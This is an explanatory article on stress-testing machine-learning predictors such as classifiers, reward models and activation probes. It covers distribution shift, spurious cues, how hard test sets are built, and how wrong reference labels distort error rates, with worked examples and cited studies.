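# Testing a learned predictor on designed edge cases when the test prompts differ from its training data

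## The predictor, its training data and the stress set

A stress test of a machine-learning model measures how often the model makes mistakes on inputs that someone picked or wrote because they expected it to have trouble with them. Researchers run such tests on classifiers that sort texts into categories, on reward models, which score a language model's answers while developers train it, and on probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Error is usually higher on the stress test than on ordinary test data. The increase may mean that the model learned something shallow and failed to generalise, but it can also come from inputs unlike anything in the training data, a change in what the labels mean, mistakes in the answer key, or the test writers' habits of phrasing.

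All these models are predictors, meaning they are fitted to map an input to a label or a score. Developers fit a predictor on its training items, which are documents, conversations or outputs. The ordinary test set consists of other items from the same source that developers didn't use for fitting. The stress set consists of deliberately difficult inputs.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a predictor of this sort in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probe flags "high-stakes" requests, those where a language model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They trained it on roughly 8,000 texts written by the language model GPT-4o and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts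 and averaged about 0.916 across six outside data sets, which included medical reports, chat transcripts and social media posts. This section uses a simpler, invented classifier with the same task to define its terms.

### Average error, and how two distributions can differ

Write f for the classifier, X for a request and Y for its label, high-stakes or not. The training distribution P describes the source of the training items: how often each kind of request occurs, and how often it carries each label. A loss ℓ(f(X), Y) is the penalty for answering f(X) when the label is Y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error on P is the expected loss,

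R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which under this simple loss is just the share of wrong answers. Nobody has the whole of P, so practitioners estimate the average error from the ordinary test set, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, set out. The stress set has a distribution of its own, Q, and an average error R_Q(f). The performance gap is R_Q(f) − R_P(f).

P usually describes a flow of texts that would exist even if no one tested a classifier. The stress set's author chooses which prompts make up Q and in what proportions, so real users may not send requests in that mix.

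P and Q can differ in which inputs occur or in which label a given input receives. In an input shift, usually called covariate shift, Q(X) differs from P(X), but the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, more people might phrase their requests indirectly, while any given request is exactly as dangerous as before. In a labelling shift, also called concept shift, the same input gets a different label. McKenzie and colleagues encountered a similar problem with software agents. A question about a stock price is routine, but the same question has higher stakes when the agent answering it supplies a trading firm with live data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks labelling shift as the hardest kind for any learner, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of label.

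Label frequencies can change too. Mohseni and colleagues describe a model that learns to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer and is then used on winter patients, many more of whom are ill, though pneumonia looks the same on the film. Such a change does no harm for clear-cut inputs, but it can change the best guess for ambiguous ones. Suppose a certain vague phrasing appears in 20% of high-stakes requests and 10% of the others. If half of all requests are high-stakes, two thirds of those with the vague phrasing are high-stakes, and the best guess is to flag them. If only a tenth of all requests are high-stakes, the proportion falls to 0.02/0.11, about 18%, and the best guess is to let them pass, even though the meaning of "high-stakes" is the same. Test sets often have equal numbers of each label, as McKenzie and colleagues' does, so this can happen wherever the training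 items had a different balance.

All of this assumes that we can compare P and Q on the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that we can compare how the two distributions label inputs only in the overlap, the region of inputs that occur in both. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make this precise. Because P determines no label for an input that never occurs under P, the usual measure of labelling shift can take any value, and no amount of data will estimate it. Their substitute pairs training inputs with nearby test inputs and compares the labels across each pair. This gives a definite number but requires a definition of "nearby".

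Inputs that are rare in the training data differ from inputs that are absent from it. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. A model trained to name shapes may have seen a few red ones in training, or none. The distinction is harder to draw for text because two long texts are hardly ever identical. Whether two bodies of text overlap depends on how they are described, for example by topic, length or directness, and a coarser description gives more overlap.

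### "Artifact" and "edge case"

The word "artifact" has two meanings in this field. It can mean a thing somebody made, so "training artifacts" can be the documents or outputs used in the fitting. In research on test sets, it mostly means a misleading by-product. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied data sets in which each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis written by a crowd worker, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that never saw the premise got 67% right on one large set, SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives about 34%. The workers had habits that gave away the label, such as using "not" or "nobody" to write a contradiction. The best of three full models, which also saw the premise, scored 93.4% on the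 items this classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

"Spurious cue" is the clearer name for a feature like that "not", which goes with the label in one data set without determining it. Gururangan and colleagues add that the cues make no single item incorrect, so the fault is in the distribution. It has also persisted, since *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports much the same negation words as signals of contradiction. Having a language model write the items does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds such cues in machine-written sets, and a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the synthetic training data of McKenzie and colleagues. The words that signalled high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and those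 that signalled low stakes included "delightful" and "whiskers".

"Edge case" is even vaguer. Engineers of self-driving cars mostly use it to mean a rare case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) holds that a case stops being a corner case once similar data enter the training set. Other writers mean a case close to a boundary. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) includes both inputs that the model misclassifies and inputs so near its decision boundary that a tiny change would alter their classification. The model's boundary may differ from the boundary between the labels themselves, where sensible people disagree about whether a request is high-stakes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021),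 a survey of safety methods, defines a corner case as anything that produces unexpected or incorrect behaviour. That definition works well for finding bugs but is useless for measuring an error rate, because inputs chosen because the predictor fails on them will show a high error rate however well it does on other inputs.

Prompts with rare content often also have an unfamiliar form. Developers commonly train a predictor on finished documents, such as whole reports or complete transcripts, and then test it on prompts of a sentence or two written for the test. The synthetic texts of McKenzie and colleagues averaged 99 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the averages for their six test sets ranged from 23 to 804. They noticed that the probe raised many false alarms on very short utterances without context, such as "What's the schedule?" A stress set of one-line prompts could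 cause similar errors whatever subject its author meant to test.

### Why testers go looking for corner cases

Stress sets are useful because ordinary test sets are poor at finding rare failures. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, observe that a held-out test weights every item equally, so the score is most sensitive to common inputs and least sensitive to rare ones. A system with 99% accuracy may still have severe faults in the remaining 1%. The score also treats all mistakes as equal, so confusing a cat with a dog counts as much as mistaking a person for an animal.

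A random test set can miss rare kinds of requests that the classifier always gets wrong. If one request in 500 is of such a kind, a random test set of 1,000 requests will contain two of them on average, adding 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. About one such test set in seven will contain none.

Software engineers have long written unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of code against a failure the tester anticipated. They deliberately test corner cases rather than reporting a program's average performance on a random sample of typical inputs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want machine learning researchers to do the same. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had already done so for hate speech detectors in *HateCheck*, which has 29 separate tests made up of short cases written by hand or generated from templates. The separate tests showed a difference that a single accuracy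 figure would have averaged out. Two classifiers built on the language model BERT recognised around nine in ten of the statements expressing open hatred of a group, but correctly classified only about one in eight of the harmless statements that negate a hateful one, such as "No immigrant deserves to die".

The analogy with software is imperfect. A programmer knows from the specification what a function should return, but, as Mohseni and colleagues note, a learned model has no formal specification and learns its target from the training data. Whoever writes a unit test for a model must therefore judge what the right answer is, and the test depends on that answer, called the reference label.

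### The classifier's results

Most requests in the invented classifier's ordinary test are plainly worded ("My father has chest pain and his arm is numb, what should I do?"). Others are indirect, with the danger mentioned in passing. The stress set contains more indirect requests and adds a kind that is absent from the training items, such as instructions to a software agent.

| Kind of request | Ordinary test: items | Errors | Error rate | Stress set: items | Errors | Error rate |
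|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 800 | 32 | 4% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Indirectly worded | 200 | 50 | 25% | 300 | 117 | 39% |
| Absent from training | 0 | – | – | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | 1,000 | 375 | 37.5% |

The performance gap is 29.3 points. Several explanations compete for it.

- The stress set has more of what the classifier already found hard. Indirect requests are 30% of it, against 20% of the ordinary test.
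- Half the stress set lies outside the overlap, and there the classifier does no better than a coin.
- The classifier failed to generalise. In the strict sense this means that it gave a wrong answer, judged by a correct reference label, which the training data gave a learner enough to avoid.
- The stress set's author draws the line around "high-stakes" in a different place from the people who labelled the training items.
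- Some reference labels are plain mistakes.
- Writing the prompts changed other things along with the intended difficulty, such as length, tone or the amount of context.
- The gap is an accident of sampling.

Sampling error cannot explain the gap. If the items in both sets are independent draws, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 26 to 33 points, though prompts from a common template are not independent and would widen it. The other explanations are harder to rule out, and more than one may be true. An indirect request can be unusual and still be one that the classifier should have got right. Input shift describes where the errors fall, but calling them a generalisation failure implies that a learner could have avoided them, and judging that requires examining the training data. The table shows that error on indirect requests rose from 25% to 39%, which a larger share of indirect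 requests cannot by itself explain. Either the labels differ or the indirect requests in the two sets are less alike than their shared name suggests.

### Where the blame can fall

People who report poor results on a stress set tend to say that "the model" failed, without distinguishing between the fitted predictor, its training data, the learning method and the stress set.

A predictor's fault may be specific to one training run. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained predictors that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. The predictors did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests. If the invented classifier's errors disappear when it is retrained with a new seed, the stress test has found a bad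 run and provides little evidence about classifiers trained this way in general. The result still shows that the training procedure included no way to distinguish the good run from the bad one.

Some failures come from the training data, and retraining with a new random seed won't fix them. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer image classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink was informative in the training data, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on that data.

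If other learning methods succeed with the same items, the predictor's learning method may be causing its errors. McKenzie and colleagues fitted several designs of probe to one training set. The design that used only the last token of a text did consistently badly on the outside data, and designs that used every token did best. The stress set can also produce apparent errors, either because a label is wrong and the predictor's answer is correct, or because a prompt is unintelligible and has no correct answer.

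A predictor's errors still matter when they come from unfamiliar inputs, which textbooks call input shift. If a company puts the invented classifier in front of a software agent, the classifier will misjudge half of those requests, provided the labels are right and the company's requests resemble the test's. The cause of the errors affects how to fix them. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. If Maryland merely has more of the people who were already hard to predict, the developers can reweight the old data and refit the model. If Maryland has groups that West Virginia lacks, someone must survey those groups. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the model needs fresh labels from Maryland or more facts about each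 person.

The cause of the errors also limits what they show. If the classifier fails only on a kind of request that was absent from its training data, that is a good reason not to use it on such requests. But it is weak evidence that the classifier learned only keywords, since one that understands ordinary requests might fail just as badly on the new kind.

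## How stress sets are built and what else changes with them

The method used to obtain a stress set's items partly determines whether a performance gap comes from the predictor or from the test. The five common methods all make the test harder, but they also cause unintended changes in other properties of the items.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|---|
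| Writing from a specification | A list of abilities or types of failure | Cases with a known purpose and label | Length, repetitive wording, balance of labels |
| Generation from blueprints | Human outlines and a language model | Finished prompts with notes on the right response | Style of the authoring model, length, difficulty if people discard easy drafts |
| Filtering with an adversary model | Labelled items and a model | Items whose labels the model doesn't easily predict | Disagreement among annotators, share of wrong labels, extra difficulty for related models |
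| Writing against a live model | People, a task and a model that answers at once | Items the model gets wrong | Writers' habits, extra difficulty for related models |
| Selection on past failure | Existing items and earlier systems' results | Items those systems failed | Mix of topics, share of unlucky results, differences between systems |

### Writing from a specification

A specification is a written list of what the test should cover. The hate speech tests in *HateCheck* and the stress tests that Naik and colleagues wrote for sentence-pair classifiers both follow one. The author knows why each item is in the set and can label it before running any model on it. But the items tend to be short and alike, especially if they come from templates, and a predictor that gets one wording wrong will probably get its near-copies wrong too. Changing one thing about existing items avoids many of these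 side effects.

A specification can also unbalance a test set's labels. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests rubrics, the marking schemes that language models write for scoring other models' answers, which developers use as rewards in training. The specification lists six reasons a packet of documents might not answer a question, such as a false premise or credible sources that contradict each other. Each of the 169 items lists the claims an honest answer may and may not make. An honest answer to any item has to admit that the documents don't settle the question, so a rubric that rewarded every refusal would pass the whole test.

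Qin and colleagues therefore added 48 questions that the documents do answer, 36 of which resemble the unanswerable ones. Rubrics from three models ranked the correct answer first in all 144 cases. A crude rubric that rewarded only decisiveness also passed, so this check can detect only gross over-caution.

An author can also apply a specification to existing data, and which examples it selects then depends heavily on the exact rule. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, used a large set of annotated photographs to test whether classifiers could detect a given object, such as a cow, in misleading surroundings. They tried two definitions of misleading. Under the first, a picture containing a cow was hard if the things that usually accompany cows, such as grass, were missing. Under the second, it was hard if its captions differed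 from typical captions for cow pictures. A picture of cows standing on pavement was hard only under the first rule, while a photograph of a giraffe with some cows on the grass behind it was hard only under the second.

Madras and Zemel set the thresholds so that both rules selected the same number of pictures for each object. They then compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises error on whichever group of training items has the highest error. The measured benefit of group DRO depended on which rule selected the pictures. For fire hydrants, group DRO had a higher AUROC than ordinary training under the companion rule (0.946 against 0.913) but a lower one under the caption rule (0.823 against 0.840). Averaged over twelve objects, its advantage was 0.046 under the companion rule and half that under the caption rule. Group DRO probably did better under the companion rule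 because the researchers had used companion objects to define its training groups, so that rule tested something close to what the method had trained for.

### Language models as authors

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a small stress set called EdgeBench-Pilot for *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. A single confident answer is the wrong response to its prompts because objectives conflict, people with a legitimate interest disagree, or essential information is missing. In one prompt, a user wants an email announcing the "go-live" date of a dashboard, but the timeline has separate dates for the end of the beta, technical access and the public launch. The assistant should ask which date the user means or leave a placeholder.

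Five PhD researchers first wrote 50 blueprints, 20 about conflicting objectives, 20 about disagreement and 10 about missing information. Each blueprint specifies the subject, the kind of difficulty, how the request should look innocent, the failure it should provoke, and what the prompt must include and which shortcuts it must avoid. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview turned the blueprints into 100 draft prompts. The 30 from GPT-5.5 had already passed stress-testing by hand. Of the 70 from DeepSeek and Gemini, the researchers kept 45 as written, had the other of those two models revise 16, and dropped 9 for being too obvious, redundant or too similar to an ordinary safety refusal. The final 91 prompts include 34 about conflicting objectives, 38 about disagreement and 19 about missing information, which is close to the proportions in the blueprints.

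Four language models answered every prompt. Of the 364 responses, 13.7% were "edge-aware", meaning they recognised the hidden difficulty and dealt with it properly. Including partial successes raises the share to 27.2%. Bao and colleagues call the set a diagnostic demonstration, "not a population-level benchmark or a model leaderboard". They designed it to concentrate failures, so the 13.7% is not an estimate of how often these models would handle real users' requests well.

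A language model judged each response, which adds some uncertainty to the scores. Three researchers independently labelled 50 of the responses, and the judge agreed with their majority on 84%. On prompts with missing information it agreed on only 71%, mostly because it tended to accept a definite answer with caveats where the researchers wanted a clarifying question. The measured success rate for those prompts is therefore probably a little too high.

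These prompts differ from ordinary requests in more than their intended difficulty. The instructions asked for realistic, professional requests of 80 to 170 words, which excludes the very short messages that caused false alarms in McKenzie and colleagues' probe. The 91 prompts are not independent samples of difficulty, because there are almost two per blueprint. Dropping the obvious drafts also made the set harder than the blueprints alone would have.

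The model that writes a test can also bias its results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models create translation tests and found that each test favoured the model that wrote it. The bias came partly from the test texts and partly from using the same model as judge, and with both in place each model ranked itself first. Telling the models to vary the texts did not remove the bias, because each kept its own style, but measurably more diverse texts reduced it. *Silencer* (2025) found a less uniform pattern among seven models. The biases had several causes, and some models scored worse than they should have on most of the tests, so an evaluator can't assume that the authoring model always gains. In EdgeBench-Pilot, DeepSeek and Google supplied two of the three authoring models and three of the four models tested, which is another reason not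 to draw conclusions from small differences between the tested models.

A classifier or probe can be sensitive to who wrote the text it reads. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on texts written by GPT-4o. If someone tests it on difficult prompts written by a different language model, the style changes along with the difficulty, and either could raise the error rate.

Models also leave traces unrelated to style. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and it made option A the correct answer 84% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.9%, about the same as guessing. That cue was easy to find once someone counted the correct letters. Huang and colleagues point out that the errors a filter misses are much harder to see than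 the good items it wrongly deletes.

### Filtering with an adversary model

Adversarial filtering starts from a finished data set and removes the items that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. AFLite is the best-known algorithm for this. Its inventors used it to make WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and filtered the data before dividing them into training and test items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts AFLite to filter only evaluation data. The paper applies it to SNLI and MNLI, two similar sets of premise–hypothesis pairs, and to Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. With the paper's settings for MNLI, the procedure is as follows.

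1. Fine-tune the adversary on a tenth of the training items. Then use it to convert each training and evaluation item x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), which stays fixed from here on.
2. Draw 50,000 training items at random and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from Φ(x). Apply it to the training items outside the draw and to all the evaluation items. Do this 64 times with fresh draws.
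3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that match its reference label. If L_j is the j-th classifier and y the reference label, an evaluation item's score is the number of classifiers with L_j(Φ(x)) = y, divided by 64.
4. Remove every evaluation item that scores 0.75 or more, which means that at least 48 of the 64 classifiers got it right. Remove training items by the same threshold, but no more than the 10,000 most predictable.
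5. Repeat from step 2 with what remains. Stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training items or the training set has shrunk to a target size. The surviving evaluation items are the stress set.

The classifiers are never fitted on the evaluation items. A round can remove any number of these items, and in most cases the first round removed more than half.

The filtering algorithm compares predictions with the reference label even when that label is wrong, which tends to concentrate wrong labels in the items it keeps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong label, and the simple classifiers reliably find the true answer for 80% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled items. The algorithm removes 760 of the 950 correctly labelled items and keeps 190. It also keeps at least 40 of the mislabelled items, because the true answer counts as a mistake on those items. The share of wrong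 labels rises from 5% to at least 17%.

Phang and colleagues used 18 pretrained language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both as adversaries and as the models under test. All date from 2021 or earlier and are far smaller than current models, so their scores are of historical interest, but the filtering would work the same way with newer models. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, perhaps because those tasks were already harder for the models, which left fewer easy items to filter out.

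The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary filtered the items, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Sampling error is part of the reason. With strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so adjacent models were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items had survived filtering, each score would have had a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than that gap. Rankings were more stable on the two commonsense sets, where scores stayed further above chance.

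A difficult test item does not necessarily help compare models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) notes that an item every model fails cannot distinguish between them. Items that are hard but not impossible can be more useful. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that the difficult texts it selected ranked models better than randomly chosen texts did. However, choosing items because they separate models can make results less stable. In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), the items that separated models best also tended to be the ones whose results changed with the settings of the test procedure. Depending on those settings, four different models could rank first on the full benchmark, compared with an average of 5.1 on 100 random items and 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating items.

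AFLite also penalized models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on a set filtered by an adversary with the same base. Nearly all the models fell, typically by several places, and none rose. The only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which had no room to fall. The adversary and the tested model were fine-tuned separately, so their shared pretraining is the most likely source of the penalty. A stress set filtered with a probe's own language model will therefore probably overstate how hard the items are for other probes.

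Human annotators also agreed less on the surviving items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation item, and the data sets include only items on which at least three agreed, so agreement on any item lies between 60% and 100%. Average agreement was 88.5% for the full MNLI set and 88.1% for the full SNLI set, but 73.2% for both after filtering with the strongest adversary. Items removed in the first round had agreement of around 90%, whichever adversary removed them. The remaining items might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and agreement alone doesn't show which. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several adversaries might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but it would not solve this problem, since every adversary left a set with lower agreement than the original.

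### People writing against a live model

Test makers can ask people to write new items instead of filtering old ones. A model answers each item immediately, and the writer sees whether it was right. Writers have an incentive to find items the model gets wrong. This produces original items with human-written labels, but it also gives writers a strong reason to reuse any trick that works.

ANLI is a set of premise–hypothesis pairs collected over three rounds, in which writers tried to mislead a target model. The target was BERT-Large in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3, and the ANLI team retrained it each time on the data collected so far. Phang and colleagues trained their own models only on MNLI and SNLI, then tested them on ANLI. About half scored at chance on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3 most did, apart from the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance.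 A model can only do that if something steers it towards wrong answers, and here the writers had spent two rounds looking for items that mislead RoBERTa-Large. If test makers keep only the successful attempts, the target model scores zero by construction, and some of that effect carries over to a separately trained copy.

AdversarialQA applies the method to questions about a passage, with separate sets written against BiDAF (an older system), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Models trained on ordinary questions did worse as the adversary got stronger, but almost all scored above 20 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The adversary's score again seemed to fall somewhat more than other models' scores. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering because only two of the adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models tested.

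### Selecting items that earlier systems failed

The easiest way to build a hard test is to run some existing systems on a large pool of items and keep the ones they got wrong. Huang and colleagues began with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had missed. The seven models averaged 73.2% on the full pool, or about 1,951 correct answers. All seven had answered the 969 discarded questions correctly, so on the remaining questions they averaged about 982 correct out of 1,696, or 57.9%. Discarding those questions lowered the average by 15 points without changing any of the models' answers.

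A model not used in the selection should lose slightly less, since it will have got some of the discarded questions wrong. One such model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 72.0% to 59.0%, which implies that it had answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly. The researchers also repeated the selection with one model left out at a time. The left-out models kept nearly the same order, and the only two that changed places had been less than a point apart on the full pool. So a mild rule, which keeps a question if any of the seven models fails it, did little harm to comparisons. The set didn't stay difficult, though. The original seven had scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, and within six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard were above that range, the best at 91.6%.

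Qin and colleagues used a stricter rule for Hard-45, a set of 45 unanswerable questions from *ImpossibleRubrics*. A rubric fails on a question if it scores a dishonest answer at least as high as an honest one. They included a question if rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on it. Across eleven models, rubrics failed 8% to 26% of the time on the main set of 150 questions and 36% to 98% of the time on Hard-45.

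Much of that increase comes from real difficulty. Rubrics by Claude Opus 5 failed on 12 of the main set's questions, and all 12 were among the 26 that the main set shares with Hard-45. But the selection also raised the share of questions with contradictory sources, from 25 of the 150 to 22 of the 45. The 19 questions in Hard-45 that aren't in the main set must be the ones that the researchers added later, during targeted audits.

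Luck also affects which questions enter a stress set, because a language model asked twice for a rubric will write two different ones. A question can enter Hard-45 because the reference models happened to write bad rubrics for it. When Qin and colleagues had three of the models write new rubrics for the same 45 questions, the failure rate averaged over repeated attempts fell from 71% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 96% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 98% to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rates so close to 100% had little room to rise, so the drop alone is weak evidence of luck. Results also varied within individual questions, and for Opus 4.8, 27 of the 45 had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't.

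Selection also widened the differences between models. Haiku 4.5's failure rate was 5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's on the main set and 19 points higher on Hard-45, even with the repeated rubrics. Some rankings also changed. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest failure rate on the main set, at 26% against 18% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but a lower rate than either of them on Hard-45. Selecting on the failures of particular models can cause such a reversal, because it raises those models' failure rates the most.

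The same mechanism could explain part of the rise in the invented classifier's error on indirect requests, from 25% in the ordinary test to 39% in the stress set. Suppose the author drafted 468 indirect requests, no harder than the ordinary ones, and ran the classifier on them. At an error rate of 25%, it would get 117 wrong. If the author then discarded 168 of the correctly answered requests as too easy, 300 would remain with the same 117 errors, which gives the 39% in the table. Someone who has only the finished stress set can't detect this selection, but an author who kept the discarded drafts could correct for it.

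## Whether the reference labels are right for edge cases

Every error rate in the invented classifier's table depends on the reference labels. These labels are usually good enough for ordinary items, but stress sets concentrate on items where people find it harder to decide the right answer.

Labels quickly become less reliable near the boundary between high and low stakes. Suppose each label is the majority vote of five annotators drawn at random from a large pool. If 95% of the pool would call a request high-stakes, the majority will vote the other way about 0.1% of the time. If only 60% would, this rises to 32%, and two separate panels will disagree on 43% of such requests.

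The labelling instructions may not cover rare inputs, and annotators may lack the knowledge to judge them. Some labels concern things that nobody has checked, such as whether a language model was deliberately deceptive. The way a test set is built can also increase the share of doubtful labels. AFLite, for example, tends to keep disputed and mislabelled items.

### Ways a label can be wrong

Some labels are mistakes that the annotator would correct on a second look, after misreading a request or pressing the wrong key. Answer keys written by experts contain such mistakes too. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the problem as stated, but their answer differed from the one in the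 key.

Other prompts are underspecified, meaning they lack the information needed to determine a right answer. "Can I take two of these?" is harmless if "these" are mints and possibly dangerous if they are sleeping pills. An annotator has to imagine a context to choose a label, and the classifier's answer may fit another context equally well.

Annotators can also disagree when they have all the relevant information. For example, a user might ask for help wording a resignation letter and mention that they have no other job lined up. Sensible annotators could differ on whether that request is high-stakes.

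Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is only noise. They took 100 premise–hypothesis pairs from each of five data sets and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the hypothesis was, on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If a pair has one true answer and people make random errors around it, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of bell curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better.

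One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the single curve and the mixture differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better, which it wouldn't do if the extra curves described only noise. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

More context did not settle these disagreements. In a further experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could make ratings noisier, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory. The result is still a reason not to assume that a longer prompt will resolve every disputed label.

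A difference in labelling rule is harder to notice. Suppose the people who labelled the training items counted any serious consequence as high-stakes, including financial ones, while the stress set's author counts only physical danger. They would label a question about moving one's pension savings differently, even though both followed their own rule correctly. Colleagues who know the author's rule would confirm all the author's labels, so high agreement among them would not reveal the problem. Under this labelling shift, the classifier can correctly apply the rule it learned and still be marked wrong on the test.

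### How label errors create a gap

Let a be the share of items on which a predictor is truly right, and e the share of reference labels that are wrong. In a two-label task the predictor gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to agree on. If the label errors are independent of the predictor's errors, its measured accuracy is

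m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A predictor that is truly right on 90% of items in both the ordinary test set and the stress set will score lower on the stress set if more of that set's labels are wrong. If 2% of the ordinary labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 88.4%. If 15% of the stress labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78.0%, which is 10.4 points lower.

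Independent label errors also shrink the measured differences between predictors. On the same stress set, a predictor that is truly right on 80% of items would score 71.0%, so a real difference of 10 points appears as 7. The better predictor still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings show how much a change of labels can affect measured accuracy. They converted the slider positions into the usual three labels, took the majority for each pair, and compared the results with the predictions of BERT, which they had fine-tuned on each data set. For the same predictions on the same MNLI pairs, accuracy was 81.8% with the original labels and 68.7% with the new ones. Accuracy also fell on three of the other data sets, and on the fourth, where BERT did badly either way, it rose by a point. The new labels aren't necessarily better. The new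 annotators used a slider and had different instructions, so part of the drop may come from a change in the labelling rule.

The invented classifier's error on indirect requests rises from 25% on the ordinary set to 39% on the stress set. For label errors alone to explain this rise, 28% of the stress set's labels for indirect requests would have to be wrong, assuming the ordinary labels are all correct and label errors are independent of the classifier's errors. Carelessness is unlikely to produce that many wrong labels, but a different labelling rule could.

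The independence assumption often fails. Annotators and a predictor may both rely on the word "emergency" and make the same mistakes. Or the same language model may have labelled both the training items and the stress set, in which case the predictor has probably learned some of its mistakes and will be marked correct for repeating them. In the example with 15% wrong labels, if these include every item the predictor gets wrong, its measured accuracy is 95%, above its true accuracy of 90%. If the wrong labels all fall on items it gets right, the measured figure is 75%. Keeping items because the predictor's answer differs from the label pushes the result towards the lower figure.

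### Two audits of hard benchmarks

Two audits from 2026 found widespread faults in the answer keys of two benchmarks for general models that write code or solve mathematical problems. Because the tasks differ, the error rates don't carry over to the labels of a text classifier. The audits are still relevant to stress sets by analogy, because experts prepared both benchmarks and many of the faults went unnoticed until models became good enough for people to question the remaining failures.

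SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems. In each, a model receives a bug report and the relevant code, and it passes if its revised code passes a set of hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138.

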